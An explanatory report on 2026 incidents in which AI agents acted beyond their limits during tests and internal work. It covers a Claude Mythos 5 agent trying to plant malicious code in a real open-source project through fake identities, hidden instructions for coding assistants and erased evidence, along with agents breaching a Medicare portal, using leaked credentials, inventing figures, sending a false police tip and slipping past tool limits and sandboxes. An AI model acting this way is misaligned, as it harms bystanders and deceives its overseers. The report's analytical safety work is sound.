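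Anthropic's training choices may explain part of the difference. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which had practised on deliberately impossible tasks where it could earn a reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version, partly because staff found that version more usable and partly because the company suspected that the exercises made the model lazy. It now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake. In a later experiment, it gave a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 a wider range of them. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, that copy averaged about 2.8 in simulated tests, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

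## Internet access granted on purpose: the UK AI Security Institute's incident

In July 2026, UK AISI's agents had internet access because the institute had granted it. The published accounts mention no prompt telling the agents they were offline, whereas Anthropic's prompts in the Irregular tests had told the models that they were. Yet Claude Mythos 5 again attacked outside parties and again wrote that they were part of the exercise. The case therefore helps test Anthropic's first explanation of its own incidents, which was that a false instruction had misled the models.

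### Seven models on two ranges

From 25 to 28 July, UK AISI tested seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in 122 runs to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. According to OpenAI, the agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag.

Each agent worked in a virtual machine. UK AISI had switched off the developers' misuse classifiers. It had also given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions close to a real attacker's.

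No agent escaped from its sandbox, and UK AISI found none that tried to. In the terms of the institute's protocol, host isolation held, but there was hardly any network isolation to test.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

UK AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also gives nine.

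| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) warns against using the figures 17 and 2 to compare the models, because the institute's report doesn't establish that the institute tested them under the same conditions. The shares in the table account for the different numbers of runs, but not for differences in the range or the prompt.

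Chance alone is a poor explanation for the gap, because a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time if the two models were equally prone to misbehave and every run were independent. The runs weren't independent, though, because one agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where developers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had left, and later agents found and used them.

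GPT-5.6 Sol made the same kind of contact during its run. It used a GitHub access token that another lab's agent had left in public to check whether a machine in the range was contacting GitHub. It registered accounts with outside providers. It also made a server in its own test environment reachable from the public internet, with attack code for software on the range. The set-up didn't work, and OpenAI reports no evidence that any real system contacted it.

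UK AISI had put the agents in separate sandboxes, but GitHub connected them much as the package mirror had connected OpenAI's agents.

### The attack on an open-source project

Most of the 19 actions were part of one line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent. After the intended methods failed, the agent began searching the internet for anything connected with the exercise. According to The Hacker News, it found a developer's software project on GitHub whose name matched a keyword from the range's theme. That project led the agent to a second developer, whose email domain matched an entry in the agent's own DNS cache. Neither developer was connected to UK AISI.

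The agent planned a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that the real target is expected to install. It assumed a machine in the range would automatically download an update of the second developer's program. No machine in the range used the program, so even a successful attack could not have produced the flag.

The agent first posted a false bug report containing hidden instructions for AI coding assistants. It then proposed a change to the program that combined a working bug fix with concealed malicious code. If the maintainer had accepted the change, the code could have infected anyone working on the project and anyone who later downloaded the program.

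A bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious. The agent denied it and rewrote the history of its proposal to remove the evidence. Using a second account, it posed as a user of the program who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, then used the first account to thank the second for its independent check. The agent went through three versions of the malicious code, replacing each one after someone exposed it. It also sent the maintainers five file transfers under false identities, of which two carried malicious code and three were attempts to persuade a maintainer to accept the change.

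The maintainer closed the proposal. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests, creating fake identities* reports that the whole sequence lasted 34.5 hours. Anthropic called the deception a severe form of dishonesty that it had not seen in any internal evaluation, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026).

UK AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, but acknowledges that much of this was due to other people's caution. A member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment, and the maintainer refused it. The institute says that several attempts nearly succeeded and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

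### Why the agents left the range

The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in UK AISI's prompt made it seem that every solution required the agent to go beyond the permitted scope. These runs resemble the impossible tasks at OpenAI. But some of UK AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. The institute's August post doesn't break the ten runs down by prompt, so the size of the mistake's effect is unknown.

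UK AISI had also not defined what the agents could do online. The prompt named the networks they could attack and several systems they had to leave alone, but the rest of the internet was on neither list. The institute thought it unnecessary to forbid attacks on outsiders because it expected the models' training to prevent them. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) prints the standing instructions, which also urged the agent not to give up if its first approach failed.

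The list of forbidden targets did not include the maintainer's account. This omission probably mattered, but Mythos 5 seldom used it as an excuse. When UK AISI researchers later asked the model whether the maintainer was real, it mentioned the omission in under 1% of its answers.

Nobody was watching the runs as they happened. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July. During the main attack, a separate model that summarised the agent's reasoning apparently refused to continue because the text was about deceiving maintainers and evading detection. Monitoring built for the evaluation could have used such a refusal as a warning sign.

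Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* praises the institute's report but asks why it ran such a test, with so few controls, four days after OpenAI had announced its own incident. Three months earlier, UK AISI had also published the OpenClaw results, which warned about agents connected to outside systems. The institute concedes that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough. The lapse is harder to excuse because the institute already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations.

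Willison was surprised that UK AISI had put no limits on the network, but not at all surprised that the agents then attacked real targets. He is right that the open connection made the attacks possible, and a strict allow-list would probably have prevented nearly all of the 19 actions. But the connection alone doesn't explain why some agents used it to deceive people, because the agents in 34 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs and 34 of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs also had internet access and took no unsanctioned action.

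### What Mythos 5 wrote about its targets

Early in its run, the agent ruled out one method of attack because causing real-world harm was "completely off the table". *Obsolete* reports that the agent then, while carrying out the attack, went back and forth over whether it was in a simulation. Eventually it wrote, "This is happening on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine," and carried on. UK AISI said in August that the evidence about what the agent believed was mixed.

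An agent that works for many hours produces more text than its model can take in at once, so the control program periodically has the model summarise its progress and continue from the summary, a process called compaction. Mythos 5's summary referred to the maintainers as "personas", meaning invented characters. The model had guessed that the maintainers were part of the exercise, and after compaction it would read that guess as an established fact.

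On 23 October, UK AISI and Anthropic each published a study of the incident. Both groups replayed the original transcript from chosen points, as Anthropic had done with the Irregular incidents. They discussed their findings with each other as they worked, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than two fully independent studies would provide.

### The October replays

Järviniemi and colleagues started from the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They edited the model's summary of its work, replacing words such as "personas" with neutral ones and then making up to 16 further edits. Some of these removed details the model had wrongly treated as clues, while others added statements that the maintainers were real people outside the scope of the exercise or that the attack would have real consequences.

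After editing the summary, the researchers either let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer. A second model, Claude Opus 5, simulated the replies from Mythos 5's tools, so nothing reached the internet. The team tried nine versions of the summary, with 0 to 16 edits, and let Mythos 5 continue from each version 25 times.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 wrote more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its behaviour didn't change. With all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every run. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack the maintainers and to undo what it had already done to them. Mythos 5 still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

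These numbers count preparing an attack, as well as attempting one, as carrying on. Even with all 16 edits, the summary listed the malicious code change among the next steps. The model's notes were therefore contradictory, with facts that weighed against the attack and a plan that included it. The results show that Mythos 5 tended to follow the plan. It might have obeyed more reliably if the prohibition had been in the operator's prompt, where limits on scope normally appear.

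Mythos 5 launched the GitHub attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one of the starting points, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Infobae reports that the share fell from 83% to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's notes, before the attack had begun, to warn that its actions could harm real people.

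The same kind of information had much less effect once the attack was under way. Mythos 5 stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in 5% when Anthropic inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real. Anthropic calls this "momentum". After several steps, the model concluded from its own progress notes that someone had already validated its approach.

UK AISI's result fits this well. Its replays also began in the middle of the attack, after the agent had posted the hidden instructions for coding assistants. In 25 runs, Järviniemi and colleagues never saw the model stop after 16 edits. That is compatible with a true stopping rate of up to about 11%, so it doesn't conflict with Anthropic's 5%.

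The direct prohibition stopped the attack in 22 of those 25 runs, even though the attack was already under way. It had far more effect on Mythos 5 than information about whom it was attacking. Anthropic had found similarly that Opus 4.7 left the real company alone after a direct instruction from the operator. A clear rule about internet use would therefore probably have prevented much of the July behaviour, but a safeguard that fails in 12% of attempts can't replace a network limit.

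### Mistaken belief, biased reasoning or no thought of harm

In UK AISI's replays, as in Anthropic's earlier reruns of the malicious-package case, Mythos 5 became more likely to say that its targets were real but kept attacking them. This is strong evidence against the explanation that it attacked mainly because it mistakenly believed the targets weren't real.

Järviniemi and colleagues favour "motivated reasoning" as the explanation, which is much the same as the biased reasoning that Anthropic described in September. They identified 15 kinds of bad argument that the maintainer was simulated. The most common, in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained a settings file for Claude's coding assistant. Mythos 5 treated this as a sign of a planted target, although many human developers use such assistants. In 12% of answers, it cited dates in 2026 as evidence, even though it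 was released in June 2026. In 17%, it reasoned circularly that a genuine exercise would never authorise an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer couldn't be a stranger.

All the bad arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers treat this as a sign of bias, but some imbalance is to be expected because the maintainer was real. A model that correctly concluded this had good evidence available and less need for bad arguments.

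Asking the same questions after every turn of the attack gives better evidence. The longer Mythos 5 went on, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated. Opus 5 reviewed what the tools had returned during those runs and judged that the new information counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, and supported a link in only one. An honest investigator would therefore have become less sure that the maintainer was part of the exercise.

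Motivated reasoning can't explain every attack, because often the model didn't reason about harm. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the replays with an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In many of the others, the model apparently never considered the question. The evidence suggests that Mythos 5 has two different problems. It sometimes talks itself into the wrong answer, and it sometimes doesn't think about harm unless someone asks, even though it then gives the right answer.

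Asking a model about harm before it takes a risky step might help with the first problem. But its answers become less reliable during an attack, so the question would need to come early.

All of this relies on what models write in their reasoning and answers, which may not reflect what drives their behaviour. The study also depends heavily on Opus 5, which simulated the tools, classified the results and was one of the models tested.

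### What a replay can establish

A replay keeps the model's history fixed while researchers change one thing. A warning before the attack lowered the attack rate from 83% to 13%, and the warning is very likely the cause because the replays were otherwise the same. Replays can also show whether the original outcome was a fluke. Mythos 5 usually attacked when replayed from the point Anthropic chose, but the research model that backed off in the Irregular tests rarely backed off again.

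A replay cannot show how often a model would reach that point in the first place. The chance that a new run leads to the attack is roughly the chance of reaching a similar point multiplied by 0.83. If one run in 43 gets there, the result is

0.83 × 1/43 ≈ 1.9%.

If one run in five reaches that point, the rate across all runs is about 17%. Both starting figures are invented, but they show why the 83% can't be compared with the 21% of Mythos 5 runs that involved unsanctioned actions of any kind.

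The answer also depends on which point in the transcript investigators choose. They naturally pick a moment just before something went wrong, but Anthropic's results before and during the attack show how much the answer can change within one transcript.

The comparison between models is also limited because the three other models in Anthropic's replays had to continue from a history that Mythos 5 had written, including its mistaken theory about the range. The figures of 0% to 13% measure how readily they adopted its plan. On their own, they might never have formed such a plan, or they might have found a different way to cause harm.

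### A hundred invented scenarios

To find out whether the behaviour was more general, UK AISI's researchers built 100 simulated hacking challenges. In each one, an agent received a summary of failed attempts on a permitted target and could then choose to attack somebody outside the exercise. The researchers recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and looked for the main reason models gave when they didn't.

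| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---:|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
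| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

These rates apply to agents that are already stuck, so they overstate the risk in an ordinary run. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, mostly because it met or expected practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. A more capable version with the same tendencies might succeed. The figure for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because it reached its text-processing limit before the end of the test in 153 of its 200 runs.

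The low figures for Anthropic's newer models are hard to interpret because those models were also more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. UK AISI's researchers decline to attribute the improvement to training, and their caution is justified, since a model that behaves well because it suspects a test would produce the same results.

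GPT-6 Astra raises the opposite problem because it correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. It might behave differently on the real internet, so its 32% figure is hard to interpret, although its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count bad behaviour as evidence of an alignment failure even when the model says it is in a simulation. Models also say this when it is false, as Mythos 5 did in July. OpenAI has found such statements in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where the work was real. They can also mislead automated monitors that read a model's reasoning. The researchers cite Anthropic's finding that its monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the earlier incidents because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

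## Routine tests that acted on public websites and government systems

The agents in the July incidents had all been told to break into something, and Anthropic's first remedies dealt with tests of that kind. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), cyber evaluations run offline by default, connected only to the model. Anthropic considered hacking tests unusually risky because they favour agents that persist and work around obstacles, and because testers run them many thousands of times.

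An agent that looks up statistics or fills in forms also runs into obstacles, and it often needs the live web to do its job. By October, OpenAI and Anthropic had both found cases of agents misusing public websites, including some run by governments, during ordinary tasks like these.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. On 18 June in the United States (early on 19 June in Australia), it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's universal health insurance programme. Researchers normally use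 the portal to look up aggregated figures.

After the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found a flaw that let it run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, in an email that the agent had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted any data, or kept a way to regain access.

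OpenAI's public statement in September was less complete. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the information the agent accessed "included aggregate health statistics and internal file names." The statement doesn't mention the program files, the settings or the test file, which shows that the agent could write to a government server as well as read from it.

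Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also described the portal as non-sensitive, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes him as saying that the evidence so far showed no broader compromise of the network. He still called the incident "obviously unacceptable" because the agent had found a way around the portal's refusal. The two judgments are compatible, since no patient appears to have lost privacy, but the government had to open a forensic investigation, set up a taskforce and plan to move the data off an ageing system.

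Marles also said that the agents' use of three other Australian sites had been "entirely normal" and that they had accessed only public information. According to the later account in Information Age, however, the agent had tried to get non-public data from one of these sites, which belonged to the Institute of Health and Welfare. Marles may have been right that no private data got out, but "entirely normal" describes the attempt poorly. The government was also investigating why its own systems had not detected the breach, which it learned about only when OpenAI wrote to Services Australia in September.

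### US government sites

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used US government websites in unexpected ways. Huamani and Burke (2026) report in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that agents accessed public information on two sites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. OpenAI found no sign that they had used SEC credentials, seen non-public information or changed anything.

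The agents had also obtained data from the US Census Bureau. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* explains that they used developer credentials they had found online. The data was public, but nobody had given the agents those credentials for the task.

OpenAI had described a similar case from May in six incident reports it published in September, which Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* summarises. An internal model looking for revenue data tried access keys that people had accidentally left in public code on GitHub. It also tried to register with temporary email addresses. One key worked, but gave it only metadata (information about the data). The model then invented the revenue figures and claimed they came from the website it had been asked to use. The person relying on the answer could have suffered more harm than the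 website.

In a third government case, Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI models, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried a simple hack on a website of the Department of Education's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its website or databases. OpenAI was still investigating when it made its September disclosure.

Transluce found data on the open web that revealed details of the agents' activity and passed it to OpenAI. It also found activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce Departments and at state government sites in California, Maryland, Illinois, Texas and New York. Some of this activity was "not clearly attributable to OpenAI," so counting all of it in the company's total would be wrong.

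OpenAI says most of the activity it has reviewed involved routine research, according to Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026). Agents went to government sites because these are authoritative sources of public information. Transluce also found that the tasks were unrelated to hacking, and that some agents began probing for weaknesses after the normal way of getting an answer failed. The Medicare agent did the same.

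Incident totals can hide the difference between reading a public page, using someone else's key and attacking a server. In September, Axios reported, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour. According to Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026), which relays the report, that number includes failed attempts, and some of the testing was designed to make models misbehave. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused any harm outside the companies. The figure gives some indication of how often models overstep their limits, but it can't be used to count victims.

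### The false murder tip

At 11:27 pm on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its assignment was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police site with a form for tips from the public.

The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the false tip. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* notes that the page gave no description of a suspect. The model also left the contact fields blank, so detectives would have had no way to question the supposed witness.

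Anthropic had barred the model from buying things, signing in to sites or opening accounts on them, giving out personal data and making destructive submissions, but had not forbidden it to send forms. A false tip to a murder investigation is arguably destructive, but to recognize that, the model would have had to consider who reads the form. UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip* suggests that the model had orders to stop before submitting. The article appears to mix up this test with another test of Haiku 4.5, in which the model had such an order and sent forms anyway.

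The police website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. The police did not explain why, so it is unclear whether another such tip would also be marked as spam. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that the department found no unauthorised access to its systems and no compromised data.

Anthropic and the police still disagree about how serious this was. Judging from the transcript, Anthropic says, Claude appears to have been producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, though the company may revise this view after further analysis. The police object that an AI system presented invented information as if it came from a person who knew something about a murder. They also called it unacceptable that they did not hear about it for two months. Anthropic's reading is plausible and relevant to how it should train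 the model, but it would have made no difference to a detective, who would have seen only the text.

### Anthropic's other cases

Anthropic described the tip in a report on 9 October, along with other cases from its search of old transcripts, which began in July. The table shows the main cases for which Anthropic gave details.

| Model | Task | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Run calculations with a university's public analysis tool | Used a software flaw to run commands on the university's server |
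| An unreleased research model | Fill in a practice copy of a government form | Submitted the real form |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fill in forms, stopping before the final step | Submitted forms several times |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Work out where someone took a photo | Queried a local government's map server directly to get paid data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gather statistics for an Anthropic researcher | Queried a state agency's database without paying the fee |

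The last case happened in everyday work inside Anthropic and was not a test. It therefore can't be explained by artificial test conditions.

Only the university case involved the kind of flaw a hacker would look for. After the tool returned an error, the model used the flaw to finish the calculations. In the two cases involving Mythos 5, the model used access tokens that the websites send to each visitor's browser so that the page can load its data. It used them to query the servers directly, which is closer to avoiding a charge than to breaking in. The government cases in Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* are the false tip and the two uses of tokens, and the headline is much stronger than they support.

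Several models, including Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5, also used free public link-shortening services to get around a limit on the length of web addresses. Anthropic had put this limit on some of its web tools partly to block injection attacks, in which an address or other input carries hidden commands.

Anthropic attributes most of these cases to what it calls persistence. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) quotes its definition, in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task as given. This fits the university server and shortened-link cases well, but not the false tip, because nothing was blocking the model and no rule forbade submitting the form. Nor does it fit Haiku 4.5's other submissions, which were mistakes made when the model treated the button as a step to another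 confirmation page. Training a model to give up sooner would probably have prevented the server and link cases, but not the form submissions.

Anthropic says all these cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins it reported in July and September. The White House used harsher language. Its Super Intelligence Force, a new unit that oversees AI development, referred to "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems" in a statement quoted in Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. Fraud normally requires an intention to deceive, but Anthropic's account of the forms describes mistakes.

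Outsiders can't easily check the claim of minimal impact. Anthropic did not name most of the affected organisations, partly because some had asked it not to. According to UA.News, The New York Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic's agents had sent 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form. The department did not process them. It is unclear whether these are among the form submissions Anthropic described.

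### Harm through ordinary use

Public forms accept text from anyone, so Haiku 4.5 could fill in the police form without breaking any security barrier. Any harm depends on what the recipient does next. An investigator may look for a witness who doesn't exist, or an official may spend time on an application that no traveller made. An unwanted email also takes up the reader's time and may lead them to act on something false.

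A single message of this kind seems trivial, but tests run at scale. Suppose an agent visits 10,000 random pages, one page in 200 has a form that a person reads, and the agent submits false information on one in ten of those forms. Then

10,000 × 1/200 × 1/10 = 5

people receive a false message from a single test. The figures are invented, but the calculation shows why choosing pages at random gives little protection. The testers don't know in advance which organisations they will affect, and they can't ask those organisations for permission.

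Searches and uploads can also do harm by sending information out of the test environment. Two of OpenAI's six September reports describe this. In one, a model uploaded a photo from its task to the internet so that it could use an outside image-search service. In the other, an agent already had the data it needed but uploaded the file to a public service so that its browser would have a source to cite. Both files left the test environment, though neither upload achieved its purpose.

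In the other report, several agents were working together on an Excel file. They couldn't open files on one another's machines because OpenAI had misconfigured the shared file system, so they put the workbook on a public website where the others could download it. If the workbook had contained salaries or medical records, this would have been a serious data leak, even though the agents had a legitimate goal and used the website as intended. According to Mediafax, OpenAI's expanded monitoring now treats this type of incident as a top priority.

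These six reports describe individual cases, and OpenAI warns against using them to estimate how often such behaviour occurs.

Monitoring for hacking is poorly suited to detecting these harms. A port sweep or an attempt to take over a server has a recognisable technical pattern, but a false tip produces the same kind of network traffic as a true one. Telling them apart requires reading the message and knowing that it was written by a language model with no first-hand knowledge of Philadelphia.

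### Taking tests off the live internet

Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access in all its internal evaluations, not just its hacking tests, until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It stopped running some public evaluations, moved others to offline versions, and rebuilt others so that their tasks no longer reach live websites. It also tightened the limits on its web tools.

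ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic tested its new detection and blocking tools on the cases it had found, and the tools blocked all of them. This test is necessary but easy to pass, since Anthropic built the tools with those cases in mind. A better test would use cases the developers had never seen.

Anthropic is also removing or repairing training environments that had rewarded models for working around the limits on their tools. OpenAI had found the same problem in its own training. Anthropic is also extending its alignment training, which had concentrated on coding, to web searches and computer use. This is sensible because most of the cases in its October report involved websites and forms.

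OpenAI reported, in connection with the Excel case, that it has switched off live internet access during training. This restriction has a significant drawback for both companies, because many customers want agents that can use the web, and a model that never practises on live websites may be worse at using them.

Removing a connection can also lead an agent to look for another one. On 6 November, Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions*, reported on an internal research model at OpenAI whose sandbox had lost its usual route out when a proxy failed. The model wrote its own network code and probed services at Amazon's cloud business to try to reach the internet. Another OpenAI model tried to trick AI graders with fake notes. The sandbox case resembles OpenAI's broken training tasks. A test designer who takes a task offline therefore has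 to make sure that it doesn't depend on the live web, or the agent will face another impossible task.

### What a copied website leaves out

An agent can press every button on a copy of a website without affecting anyone, but the copy contains only what its builders put in. Haiku 4.5 submitted forms because it expected one more confirmation page. If the builders of a copy had added that page, or had made the final button do nothing, the test would not have revealed the mistake. Mythos Preview attacked the university's server after a real tool returned an error. It would have had no reason to do so in a copy where the tool always worked.

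Copies of websites also tend to lack the flaws of old software. An imitation of the Medicare portal might reproduce its pages and statistics but not the weakness in the portal's server, so an agent that probed the imitation would find nothing. Testers can partly avoid this by running real web software, with its flaws, on their own machines, where any damage would be contained, but the test would still lack the real site's users and staff.

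An agent may also notice that a website is fake. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that newer models are better at spotting inconsistent replies from tools, artificial data and obstacles that seem designed to test them, so an environment that fooled older models may not fool newer ones. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic has the same worry and thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

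In a recent OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. One would expect the opposite from models that recognise a test. Results from a copied website could therefore make a model look better or worse than it is. But models that did better in OpenAI's tests also tended to do better in real use, so an artificial test can still help to compare models even if its failure rate differs from the rate on live websites.

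OpenAI therefore also studies how its models behave in real use, which provides evidence that no copy can. This moves the risk from the test to the product, where a model normally has more safeguards but also acts for real customers.

Some testers might keep access to the live web and block only actions such as submitting forms. Such a filter would have blocked the Philadelphia tip. The Medicare case is harder to filter because the agent attacked the server through a page meant to accept requests for statistics, and blocking all such requests would also have prevented the research.

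A copy also protects outsiders only if the agent can't reach the original. Anthropic's research model had a practice version of a government form. When the practice version failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, the model could still reach the live form and submitted that instead.

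## People who misuse test access, and limits on outside evaluators

Running a test offline keeps the agent away from real websites, but it doesn't stop a person with access to the model from directing it at a target they choose. Developers therefore restrict who gets access and what those people can see or take away. Some of these restrictions also affect what outside evaluators can find out and publish.

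### What a tester may have access to

By default, OpenAI gives outside testers models meant for the public. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that some evaluations need models with fewer safeguards, records of a model's reasoning or other non-public information. For example, biology experts used a helpful-only model to try out scenarios they had devised. A tester with bad intentions could use the same model to plan a real attack.

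The form of access affects how much damage a dishonest tester could do. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) used what it calls a "railfree" version through an API, a connection for sending prompts to a model on someone else's servers. A company can record what users send through an API and cut off their access. It can do neither if someone copies the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and runs it on their own machines.

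Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer for weeks or months, may see far more. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list, which includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). A rival could learn from the training data how OpenAI builds its models, and an attacker could look for gaps in the monitoring code.

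Evaluators also have confidential information to protect, such as their test questions. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends private or newly written test items to limit contamination. A developer that obtains an evaluator's private questions could train on them, deliberately or not. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements protect evaluators particularly poorly, which makes their results harder to trust.

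### The reports about Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability. Selected partners could use it for defensive security work under a programme called Project Glasswing. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement.

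According to Fortune (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's report, one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, which helped the group get in. The group also guessed the model's location, using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks.

According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg relied on documents and a person familiar with the matter, and screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. At the time, Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments." The Next Web reported that Anthropic had no evidence of any effect on its core systems or outside that environment. Anthropic later said that the unauthorised users no longer had access and that it had no other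 concerns about access control, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from Cal-CSIC, California's state cybersecurity centre.

The basic claim that people had access is well supported, because Anthropic ended that access. The contractor's role and the guesswork rest on Bloomberg's reporting. The claim that nobody used the model for attacks has even weaker support, because a demonstration can prove that people have access but not what they did with it over two weeks. Anthropic's quoted statements don't address how they used it.

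Project Glasswing was a restricted release rather than a capability test, but developers also rely on contractors for testing. Limits on a sandbox's outbound access would not have kept this group out, because such limits don't control who gets in. A more relevant safeguard is to give each person a separate login with only the access their work requires, and to check who is using it. Apollo Research follows a similar rule for its own staff, sharing sensitive information with as few people as practical.

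### Two researchers inside OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research piloted a much closer form of access at OpenAI, separately from their review of the Hugging Face break-in. Each organisation sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents for misaligned behaviour.

The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators could use internal code and documents and speak to some of the technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the evaluators worked on company devices that never left the premises.

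They found several new weaknesses. Agents could have used some of them to avoid monitoring or get around security limits. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not disclose the redactions on their own authority. Readers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI removed anything important from the summary.

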